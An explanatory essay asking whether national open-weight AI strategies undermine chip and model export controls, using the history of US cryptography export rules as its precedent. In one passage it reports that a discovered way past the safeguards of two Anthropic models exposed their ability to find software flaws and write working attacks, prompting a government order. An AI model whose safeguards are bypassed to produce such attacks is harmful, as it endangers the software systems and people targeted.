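# Whether national open-weight AI strategies undermine chip and model export controls, judged by the record of cryptography regulation

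## What the controls are for, and what it would mean to undermine them

Export controls on artificial intelligence limit who abroad may obtain or use advanced AI chips and AI models. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it ordered a company to withhold AI models from foreigners for the first time. In 2025 and 2026, several governments began to fund or promote open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone in the world can download and run. Many commentators argue that freely available models defeat the controls. They usually cite the American attempt to restrict exports of cryptography, which the government had largely given up by 2000.

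### How an export control works

Export controls usually work from lists, according to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The lists identify military items, and civilian items with military uses, by their technical specifications, and an exporter needs a government licence to send a listed item abroad. Officials weigh where the item is going, who will use it (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). Under "catch-all" rules, the end use alone can trigger the licence requirement, so unlisted software still needs a licence if it is bound for a chemical weapons programme.

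In the United States, the main rules for exporting civilian goods with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, applies them to everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign goods made with American technology or software. Other parts of the regulations determine which of these items need a licence, and for which countries. Moving a covered item from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or to a new user within the same country (a "transfer") may also need permission. BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that a particular export now requires a licence. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took this form.

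If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export (a "deemed export") to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the company needs a licence if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one. BIS's guidelines for applicants explain that permanent residents are exempt, as are certain protected groups such as refugees. The rule matters to AI laboratories because they employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Anthropic's account of the June order, which extended to the company's own foreign employees. It is unsettled whether a foreigner who only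 types questions into a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user never sees the model's code or parameters.

Published material is mostly outside these controls. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's continuously updated online regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. This published exclusion has two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

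### Why a model travels and a chip does not

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it, on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how to combine them, make up the whole working model. Using the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Most of the computing for training is done before the model is released, but inference needs chips every time, and the number needed grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

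Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Hosting a model this way lets developers refuse a customer, watch for abuse or switch the service off. They give up those powers when they publish the weights. As an article in Just Security, an online security law journal, explains, anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

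The size of the file is hardly an obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over three hours. The sender keeps the original, and each recipient can pass on further copies just as easily. None of these transfers goes through customs, and Brockmann notes that authorities who want to police them must fall back on audits and digital forensics.

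A chip has none of these properties. It is in one place at a time, only a few factories can make the advanced kinds, and every unit takes silicon and factory time. Someone who downloads a 1.4-terabyte model for free still has to find the hardware to run it. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about ten of them just to hold the weights. Controls on chips do have one weak point, because a user can rent chips in a third country without importing them. In November 2026, BIS extended its rules to cover much of that trade.

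### Four aims

Arguments about AI controls often go wrong because the two sides assume the controls have different purposes. The controls have at least four, and open release affects each differently.

One purpose of the controls is to slow a rival's training of AI models, which is a separate goal from slowing their deployment. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that supports the controls, writes that good ones "delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI". Training is slowed mainly by chip controls, because a rival with fewer or poorer chips takes longer to train a leading model or settles for a smaller one. Model controls also help, because a developer who obtains a leading model's weights can build on them instead of starting from nothing. Even access to a hosted model allows distillation, the training of a new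 model on another's answers.

One aim of chip controls is to limit how widely a rival can run models. A country may have an excellent model but too few chips to provide it to every analyst, engineer and military unit that could use it. The controls serve this aim whether the model is home-grown, stolen or downloaded. The November 2026 rule on rented computing partly serves it too. When announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

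*Keeping other countries reliant on the controlling state's supply.* This aim concerns countries other than the rival. The Biden administration's White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The November 2026 announcement, from an administration of the other party, also promised to promote American technology abroad. Both kinds of control can serve this aim, because a government that licenses chips and hosted models can attach conditions to them. But the aim depends on selling abroad, so it is hard to reconcile with the other three, which depend on refusing to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a warning. The United States kept the ability to deny the civilian GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to fund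 Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

*Keeping one dangerous capability from foreigners.* The June 2026 order concerned two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports suggest that the discovery of a way past the models' safeguards prompted the order, because it exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Only model controls suit this purpose. Chip controls can't single out one capability, because a chip that runs an attack tool runs a translation service equally well. This aim is also unusually easy to defeat. Even a small delay in training or a small shortage of computing has some value, but a single comparable model from another supplier may leave an order of this kind with nothing to protect.

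Each aim implies its own test of whether open release has done damage:

| Aim | Which controls serve it | What would show that open weights undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing a rival's training | Chip controls, with help from model controls | The rival reaches a given level of ability with much less computing because it can build on published weights |
| Limiting how widely a rival can run models | Chip controls | Published models do the same work on so few chips, or on such ordinary ones, that the shortage stops mattering |
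| Keeping other countries reliant | Both | Foreign governments and firms choose downloadable models over the controlling state's services, or run them on another country's chips |
| Keeping one capability from foreigners | Model controls | The excluded people can download a model of comparable ability |

### The claim in two strengths

In its strong form, the claim is that open release makes the controls pointless, so a government could repeal them and lose nothing of value. In its weak form, the claim is that open release makes the controls less effective for some aims, and the remaining benefit may or may not justify their drawbacks. The strong form is false for any control that still has a real effect on at least one aim. The weak form is much easier to establish, and the question is then how much effectiveness is lost. Either form may be true of model controls and false of chip controls,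 so a single verdict on "export controls" is of little use.

Both forms have defenders, but few say which one they mean. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, a professional association for information security, comes close to the strong form when it says that "you can't create export controls on mathematics". The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* leans the same way on hardware, arguing that as open-weight models spread and improve, computing power will matter less in the long term than a strategy of denying chips assumes. More writers defend the weak form. Another article in Just Security grants that controls may delay adversaries and make their progress harder, and denies only that controls can still determine who leads in AI. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,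 argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposed the June order, argues that a control works only on something that "lives in one place", but accepts that it can add "friction and time".

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but also that they did not stop China's DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models. Readers will see failure if they wanted the controls to prevent good Chinese models, and success if they wanted Chinese firms to have fewer chips. Those who see success will also want to know what those firms would have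 built without the shortage.

The effect of releasing weights also depends on who publishes them. When an American developer does, a Chinese laboratory may gain something it could not have made itself, which bears on the training aim. A Chinese release gives other Chinese laboratories at most the work of a domestic rival. Its larger effect is on buyers elsewhere, who gain an alternative to American supply. The day after the June order, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it with a promise of access without borders.

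A national strategy affects the controls even less directly, because companies were publishing weights before governments made it a policy. Woodward and Rogoyski credit American firms such as Meta with pioneering the practice, which Chinese firms now lead. The strategy can therefore undermine the controls only through what it adds: models that would otherwise have stayed closed, appeared later or never existed, and users who would otherwise have bought a hosted service.

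Cryptography, the technique of scrambling information so that only the holder of a key can read it, is the usual precedent because the American government has already tried to keep valuable software from foreigners. It classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the controls failed as knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software and industry pressed for change. They say the usual lesson is that export controls struggle against anything people can easily copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws the same lesson from this episode. The parallel is legal as well as technical, since the rule that now exempts other published software still has a separate exception for published encryption software. The precedent applies most directly to controls on models, which are also files. Extending it to chips requires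 showing that free software makes it less worthwhile to withhold the hardware.

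## Cryptography as a munition, 1976 to 1996: the rules and the trouble of enforcing them

Before the 1970s the American government had little need to restrict exports of strong cryptography, because almost nobody outside government made any. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, describes the field as largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A few companies sold cipher equipment, but the government kept the most advanced techniques classified. Then, between 1975 and 1977, the government published a strong cipher, and academics published a way for strangers to use one without first sharing a secret key.

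### From state secret to published method

The cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed. The National Bureau of Standards proposed it in 1975 for unclassified government work and issued it in 1977. DES scrambles a message with a key of 56 binary digits (bits), and the recipient unscrambles it with the same key. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, and critics suspected the NSA, which had recommended changes, of weakening the cipher. According to the National Research Council, the shorter key did weaken it considerably, but some of the NSA's other suggestions appear to have strengthened it against an attack that few people knew of at the time. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

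With a cipher of this kind, the two parties must share a key before they can talk securely, so somebody has to carry it to them. Armies and embassies have couriers, but two companies that have never dealt with each other do not. Paul van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* credits Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman with the solution, public-key cryptography, which they introduced in 1975 and 1976. Each user has two related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

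Diffie and Hellman also showed how two people can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. Suppose they openly choose the prime number 23 and the base 5. One of them secretly picks 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The other secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The first then raises 10 to the power 7, and the second raises 17 to the power 3. Both divide by 23 again and get a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, and must work out the 7 or the 3. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

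The state's near-monopoly on cryptography had rested on secrecy about methods and on the expense of distributing keys. Publication ended the secrecy, and public-key methods removed most of the expense. A public-key method is also short enough to memorise. The National Research Council described a cryptographic algorithm as "pure knowledge" that can cross a border in someone's head.

The NSA first tried to restrain research. One of its employees unofficially warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency also imposed a short-lived secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin. In 1980 cryptographers began voluntarily submitting papers to the NSA before publication, and the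 agency asked for few changes.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call this attempt "a dramatic failure". They are not neutral, since Diffie co-invented the technique and both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, but the record supports their judgement. In their account, officials soon realised that they could still control deployment, meaning the cryptography that companies built into products people used, and they did so through export licences.

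### The licence system

American law had two export regimes, and most cryptography fell under the stricter one. The State Department ran the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which applied to everything on the US Munitions List. Alongside tanks and missiles, that list included any equipment or software that could keep information secret. The Commerce Department ran the milder regime, the Export Administration Regulations. Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence.

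An applicant had to name the product and the final customer. Diffie and Landau explain that this suited arms sales better than commercial software because a licence took weeks or months, often longer than a company would allow for buying even a major system. Software makers also sold through resellers, who might not know the eventual buyers or might prefer not to reveal them. The NSA assessed each export's effect on national security, and the reasons for a refusal were sometimes too highly classified for the applicant to see. The State Department could also refuse for its own reasons. The National Research Council heard of an American bank that wanted cryptography for its branch in China. The department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

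Classifying cryptography as a munition also protected the controls from the argument that they were useless. For goods on the Commerce Department's list, the law required officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad and to decide within 120 days, and their decisions were subject to judicial review. The State Department, which handled munitions, had no deadline and no judicial review, and was free to ignore foreign availability. Diffie and Landau note that the law on military exports let officials bar a sale even if the customer could still obtain similar equipment.

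Exceptions accumulated. Products that only confirmed a user's identity, or showed that nobody had altered a file, moved to the Commerce Department's list, as did encryption of any strength designed solely for banking transactions. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get licences for strong encryption for their own use, but no published rule guaranteed this, and one firm was still waiting after more than a year for an approval that officials had called a rubber stamp.

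The largest concession, in 1992, covered mass-market software. Accounts differ on who made the bargain. The National Research Council's chronology, which came from the NSA, names the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Diffie and Landau name the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. The terms are not in dispute. A program moved to the Commerce Department's list if it encrypted with RC2 or RC4, two of RSA's proprietary ciphers, used 40-bit keys, and prevented users from altering the encryption or the handling of keys. To check a program, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, and the program passed if it returned the correct result. After that single review, the vendor could generally sell it abroad without asking permission for each sale.

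The Council's committee could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and supposed that it was a political compromise. A limit that low still made some sense because, as Diffie and Landau point out, an interception system has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. When few people encrypt, the system can pick out encrypted messages and record them, but when many people do, even weakly, it can't pick out the ones worth keeping and its disks fill up. Widespread 40-bit encryption could therefore hinder the NSA's bulk interception while giving an individual user little protection from anyone determined to read a particular message.

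### What 40 bits were worth

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker must try keys one by one, and on average will find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. DES uses a 56-bit key, which is 16 bits longer and so has 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as many possible values, about 72 quadrillion.

The first public demonstration came in the summer of 1995. Hal Finney, a programmer, had posted the record of a session in which he sent made-up customer details through Netscape's web browser under its exportable 40-bit encryption. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, announced the key in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995). He had searched for eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers belonging to institutions where he had worked or studied. Another team had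 found the same key two hours earlier. Richard Clayton, who kept a list of such searches, gives Doligez's average speed as 850,000 keys a second. At that speed, eight days covers about 590 billion keys, a little over half of the total, which matches Doligez's report.

Doligez's figures also cast doubt on the common claim, made by Diffie and Landau, that a personal computer in 1992 could have broken a key at that year's 40-bit limit in a month or so. His machines, three years newer, averaged roughly 7,000 keys a second each, so one alone would have needed more than two years. The limit was weak because people could easily combine machines. Later in August 1995 about 200 volunteers broke a second challenge of Finney's in under 32 hours. In January 1996, according to the National Research Council, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same job in eight days with a single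 $83,000 graphics computer. If such a machine ran constantly for three years, each key would cost about $600.

A year later, Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had broken a 40-bit message in just under three and a half hours. RSA Data Security, which objected to the export limits, had offered $1,000 to whoever did so first. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle machines on the university's network, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Bill Stewart, a reader of the same mailing list, calculated that Goldberg had been slightly lucky, since he had tried only about a third of the keys. Trying them all at that speed would have taken eleven hours. RSA had also set a 48-bit problem, with 256 times as many keys, which was solved in less than two weeks. Farber (1997), in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key*, passed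 on the company's announcement that a search with 3,500 computers had succeeded on 10 February.

All these people used general-purpose computers, which are poor tools for the job. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated what better equipment could do. They considered chips that a buyer can program for one task (field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs) and chips designed for key search alone. One $400 FPGA card would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of eight cents per key. Larger budgets gave these average times:

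| Attacker's budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | FPGAs | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

From these figures they recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use. An opponent with $10 million would need about six years to find one, and an opponent with $300 million about 70 days. They proposed at least 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, it doubles just over 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling offsets one bit of key length, so such information needed about 14 more bits. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

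The IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) records that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group with an interest in looser rules, had hired the seven experts. They apparently did the work in a one-day meeting. The NSA disputed their estimates, but its own estimate was that a Cray T3D supercomputer could search every 56-bit key in less than 453 days. In *NSA response to key length report*, Blaze and Diffie (1996) replied that a general-purpose supercomputer is an uneconomical way to search for keys, and that even this slow result should worry users of DES.

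In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit civil liberties group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a device it had built from custom chips for less than $250,000. The device tested about 90 billion keys a second, so an average search would have taken between four and five days. This was about thirty times slower than Blaze and colleagues had projected for custom chips on a similar budget, but fast enough to prove them right that 56 bits was too short. Two years earlier, a National Research Council report had judged DES likely to be "good enough for the next decade", because the Council thought only very well-funded organisations could sustain such attacks.

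The government responded to the demand for longer keys by proposing to keep copies of them. In April 1993, after AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market, the White House proposed a chip called Clipper. It used a classified 80-bit cipher, and federal agencies would hold each device's key in two parts, which investigators with legal authority could obtain and combine. Nearly every written comment opposed the proposal, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Diffie and Landau report that few people used it. In 1995 officials made exporters a similar offer. Software with keys of up to 64 bits could move to the Commerce Department's list if the vendor arranged for someone to hold the keys for the authorities.

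### Copies without a border

While hobbyists were breaking the encryption that the rules allowed, stronger software was spreading without permission. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer with no experience in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. Zimmermann gave it away on diskettes and said that nobody should use or download it outside the United States. Somebody else posted it to a Usenet newsgroup, a public discussion forum with subscribers around the world, and PGP became one of the most widely used systems for private e-mail.

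By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation into possible violations of export law. The Justice Department closed it in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the publication of PGP's source code as a printed book contributed to the decision. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether a person who releases free software in the United States is responsible when strangers take it abroad.

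The National Research Council offers a reading of the case more sympathetic to the government than that of Zimmermann's supporters. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be. The growth of a large group of users plausibly worried officials. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so the authorities had to treat a single posting as an arms export. On this reading, the government pursued Zimmermann because it had no legal means of acting on the spread itself. By the time an investigation began, prosecuting him could deter other programmers but could not recall the copies already distributed.

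Companies and universities that wanted to obey the rules could not easily tell where a downloader was. An American could legally download an encryption program from an American server, but sending the program abroad was illegal. Officials had not even settled whether the export was the upload, which took place inside the United States, or the later download by a foreigner. The Council's committee looked for a formal answer and found none. The nearest thing was a letter that the State Department sent to a California lawyer in March 1994, which seemed to accept either of two precautions. The server could admit only connections from the United States and Canada, or the operator could put the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name in a public file, beside a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only.

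Neither precaution could keep out a foreigner willing to ignore a notice or connect through an American machine. The letter protected only its recipient, and the department was not bound by its advice even in his case. Cautious distributors therefore removed more than the law may have required. Kerberos, a widely used program for checking who is logging in, contained a small amount of encryption code. Most sites that offered it removed all the cryptography, including the parts that checked logins, even though products that only check identity were exempt.

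The rules on technical data raised similar doubts. Academics were unsure whether they could discuss cryptography with a foreigner in the room or teach it to foreign graduate students. The Council found that the government generally did not enforce these rules, but that people still risked breaking the law without knowing it. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish his own encryption program.

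### One product for two markets

Export controls did not legally restrict sales inside the United States, where anyone could buy encryption of any strength, but they still weakened American products. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a product they could not export had to be profitable on domestic sales alone. Writing a second version with shorter keys was fairly cheap, but it was expensive to market and support two products that had to work together, and to tell foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

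Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in North America with keys of up to 128 bits, and offered a 40-bit version over the internet, where foreigners could download it. Americans found the download more convenient, so far more of them used the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not bother.

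If a program had a socket into which users could plug cryptography, a foreign customer could buy the program legally and add a strong cipher made elsewhere. The State Department and the NSA therefore claimed control over software that contained a socket but no cryptography, although the text of the ITAR never mentioned such products. As a result, some vendors avoided modular designs, even where the modules were internal and invisible to ordinary users. An American company could also avoid the rules lawfully by developing a product without encryption and selling the source code to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and sell the result from a country with weaker controls.

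Sources disagree about how far the government intended the domestic effect. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their influence on the American market as on foreign ones. The National Research Council reports the same effect but does not say it was intended. The FBI acknowledged to the council's committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States.

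The weakness also exposed American businesses abroad. The Council heard that intruders, apparently Chinese nationals, had broken into a multinational's office in China and copied papers and computer files. Encryption would have limited the loss, but export restrictions had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site.

### The case for delay

Senior intelligence officials told the Council's committee that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably decline as cryptography spread. They defended these rules as a way to postpone that decline. The rules also let the NSA learn how the leading products worked and influence their design, because any company that wanted to export encryption had to explain its product to the government first.

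Supporters of the controls pointed out that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. Critics replied with a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide by March 1996. The committee saw merit in both arguments. A motivated foreigner could get strong encryption, but mostly as separate programs that had little support and that users found inconvenient. Foreign vendors offered very few general products, such as word processors or e-mail systems, with built-in encryption. American firms dominated that market, so restricting their sales was bound to slow adoption everywhere. Several foreign products the committee examined had serious flaws, and one accepted a single-character key, but the committee doubted that equivalent American products were better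 on average.

The committee concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography abroad. But the controls never reached the major powers, which built their own ciphers. Few people in the United States used encryption either, although they were free to, so lack of interest explains some of the delay in adoption that officials credited to the controls. The committee blamed both the controls and lack of interest, and could not separate their effects. Even so, Diffie and Landau, who wanted the controls abolished, concede that the policy of preventing widespread use worked for forty of its fifty years.

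The costs were just as hard to measure. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only dedicated security products, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might include encryption. Companies could rarely prove that they had lost a sale because of the rules. A foreign customer who expected a long wait for a licence might never approach an American supplier.

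The committee was well placed to judge the government's case, because thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan. It found that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, although many opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the government. The National Research Council recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them, because keeping some would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It said that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, provided that vendors gave the government full technical specifications in confidence, and that the permitted strength should rise as computers improved.

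The committee also judged that the controls had been reasonably effective in containing exports of American encryption hardware, which officials could police in much the same way as other munitions. Software was harder to contain because it could be sent over a telephone line. The committee concluded that, over the long term, export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but could not contain the knowledge needed to make them.

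## Publication as the way around the cryptography rules, 1994 to 2003

The arms rules of the early 1990s exempted information that the public could already buy or read, but the State Department held that this exemption did not cover cryptographic software. A program printed in a book could count as either exempt information or cryptographic software. Phil Karn, an American software engineer, made the department decide by asking it about the same code twice, once on paper and once on a disk.

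### One program, two rulings

In February 1994 Karn asked the department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book's fifth part prints the source code of several ciphers, including DES. Source code is what a programmer writes, and a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, which a computer can execute. The department replied on 2 March that the book was in the public domain and outside its control, but that this answer did not cover two disks of code that readers could get from the author.

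A week later Karn asked about a disk containing only the code printed in the book. Officials classed the disk as a munition that needed an export licence on 11 May, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*, filed in the lawsuit that followed.

Karn appealed twice within the department and lost both times. In the first refusal, the U.S. Department of State (1994) called the code too "strategic" to leave the Munitions List. In the second, the U.S. Department of State (1995) said that the public-domain exemption applied only to "technical data", meaning know-how about making or using a weapon, and that the regulations defined cryptographic software as something else. The department said the disk needed a licence because "it can function to encrypt communications", whatever information it also contained, so it made no difference how many people had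 already read the code.

The book contained the same instructions as the disk, so the government had to explain why it treated paper differently. It answered that optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns pictures of pages into text, makes mistakes that somebody has to find before the program will run. The book also had misprints. One cipher, FEAL-8, would not have worked as printed, although the version on the disk would have.

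In *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, Karn told the court in December 1995 that he had turned printed encryption code into a working program in three and a half hours. He photocopied the book's 18 pages of code for DES and a stronger variant, Triple DES, and scanned them with ordinary office equipment. The OCR software made many errors, such as reading the digit 0 as the letter O. Karn corrected the errors he could see, then others that the compiler reported. The program then compiled but gave wrong answers. After about an hour he found the last fault, a wrong number in a printed table, and corrected it from the description of DES elsewhere in the book. He estimated that typing the code by hand and correcting it would take less than five hours.

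Two weeks later, Karn reported in *Supplementary Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr* that he had found the disk's entire contents on a public website in Italy. He found them in ten minutes and downloaded the Triple DES file in 1.7 seconds. The government had argued that many foreigners would rather trust software that came directly from a reputable source. That preference could plausibly limit how many people used the code, but not who could get it. Karn replied that programmers routinely attach cryptographic signatures to free software, which let users check who issued it.

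He also conceded that a cipher is only a small part of a usable program, which must also generate keys, manage them and deal with the user. This limits his experiment. The printed source code of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's e-mail encryption program, ran to 895 pages, and its main cipher occupied 16 of them. A foreigner who scanned a cipher from Schneier's textbook still had most of the work to do, unlike one who scanned the whole of PGP.

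### PGP as a set of books

Zimmermann published that source code as a book with MIT Press in 1995, while he was still under criminal investigation. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) said he was relying on the ruling Karn had obtained for *Applied Cryptography* and was applying for one of his own. He wrote that it would be "politically difficult" for the government to ban the export of a book found in libraries and shops, and noted that readers could scan it.

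In September, the German mathematician Hortmann (1995) announced in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that his students at the University of Bremen had scanned the book of PGP source code into about 150 megabytes of images. The book's foreword warned that it might not be exportable, but international book distributors were selling it anyway. Hortmann kept the images and every intermediate file so he could prove the code came from the printed pages rather than an illegal download. He was still trying to find out whether German law allowed him to publish the result.

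In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS) issued clearer rules. Under the passage on books, which Karn (1997) circulated, printed encryption source code was "not itself subject to the EAR", but the same code on a disk or in any other electronic form was. The administration reserved the right to control "scannable" printed code later.

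The EFF, which was sponsoring a lawsuit against the controls, argued that officials had exempted paper because they expected to lose in court if they censored books. In *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of its 1998 book about its DES-breaking machine, it wrote that "judges understand books" and suggested they might be easier to mislead about disks and the internet. This is an opponent's guess at a motive, but it fits the odd fact that officials permitted publication in the form judges knew best.

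Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., relied on the exemption for books when it released version 5.0. In June 1997 it published the source code in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, a Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, and others bought the books and took them to Norway to scan. Schumacher called the project "perfectly legal" and stressed that neither Zimmermann nor the company was taking part. Publishing the book in the United States needed no licence, and the regulations did not apply to it when it left the country. People outside the United States then made the electronic copy, so nobody had exported one.

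The work was slow. Grant (1997), in *More PGP volunteers needed*, reported that his hundred pages took about twelve hours of "mind-numbing" correction. He spent most of that time finding the right combination of spaces and tabs, which look alike on paper. At that speed, 6,000 pages would take 720 hours. The project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), puts the total at more than 1,000 hours of work by over 70 people.

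*Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), by another proofreader, lists further problems. The OCR software was designed for ordinary language, so it turned "cfb", the abbreviation for a way of using a cipher, into "cib". It also changed small letters to capitals and underscores to spaces. PGP Inc. had printed checksums, short codes calculated from the text that reveal copying errors, but the software sometimes misread those too. Some volunteers had to work without the printed page because someone had mislaid it. About 20 people finished the job in August at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands and uploaded the program from there.

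The company then made its books easier to scan. For version 5.5 it used a clearer typeface, printed tabs and repeated spaces as small black triangles, and supplied a program that repaired common scanning errors. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, published an account by Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who scanned and corrected the books with Schumacher. Using an automatic paper feeder, they needed roughly 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January to scan the set and correct 5,000 pages. Correcting a hundred pages now took between half an hour and four hours. In February 1999 Schumacher, writing under his longer name as Ytteborg (1999), announced in *Need help compiling PGP 6.0.2i* that the next set was ready too.

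The EFF printed its own code with the same tools. Its book included a one-page program that a reader could scan and correct by hand. This program checked each line of a second, more capable program against that line's checksum and opened a text editor wherever the two did not match. The second program then checked the rest of the book in the same way.

Foreigners could get PGP without the scanned copy. Version 5.0 had reached a Dutch server before the scanning was finished, presumably by illegal export. The volunteers spent two months producing a second, legal copy, which mattered to companies, universities and anyone else unwilling to use an illegally exported one. The controls failed to keep the program from anyone abroad willing to ignore them, but they delayed its lawful use. With the second set of books, that delay fell to a couple of weeks.

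### Code as speech and code as machinery

While the volunteers were scanning, three Americans were asking the courts whether the government could restrict the electronic version at all. They relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

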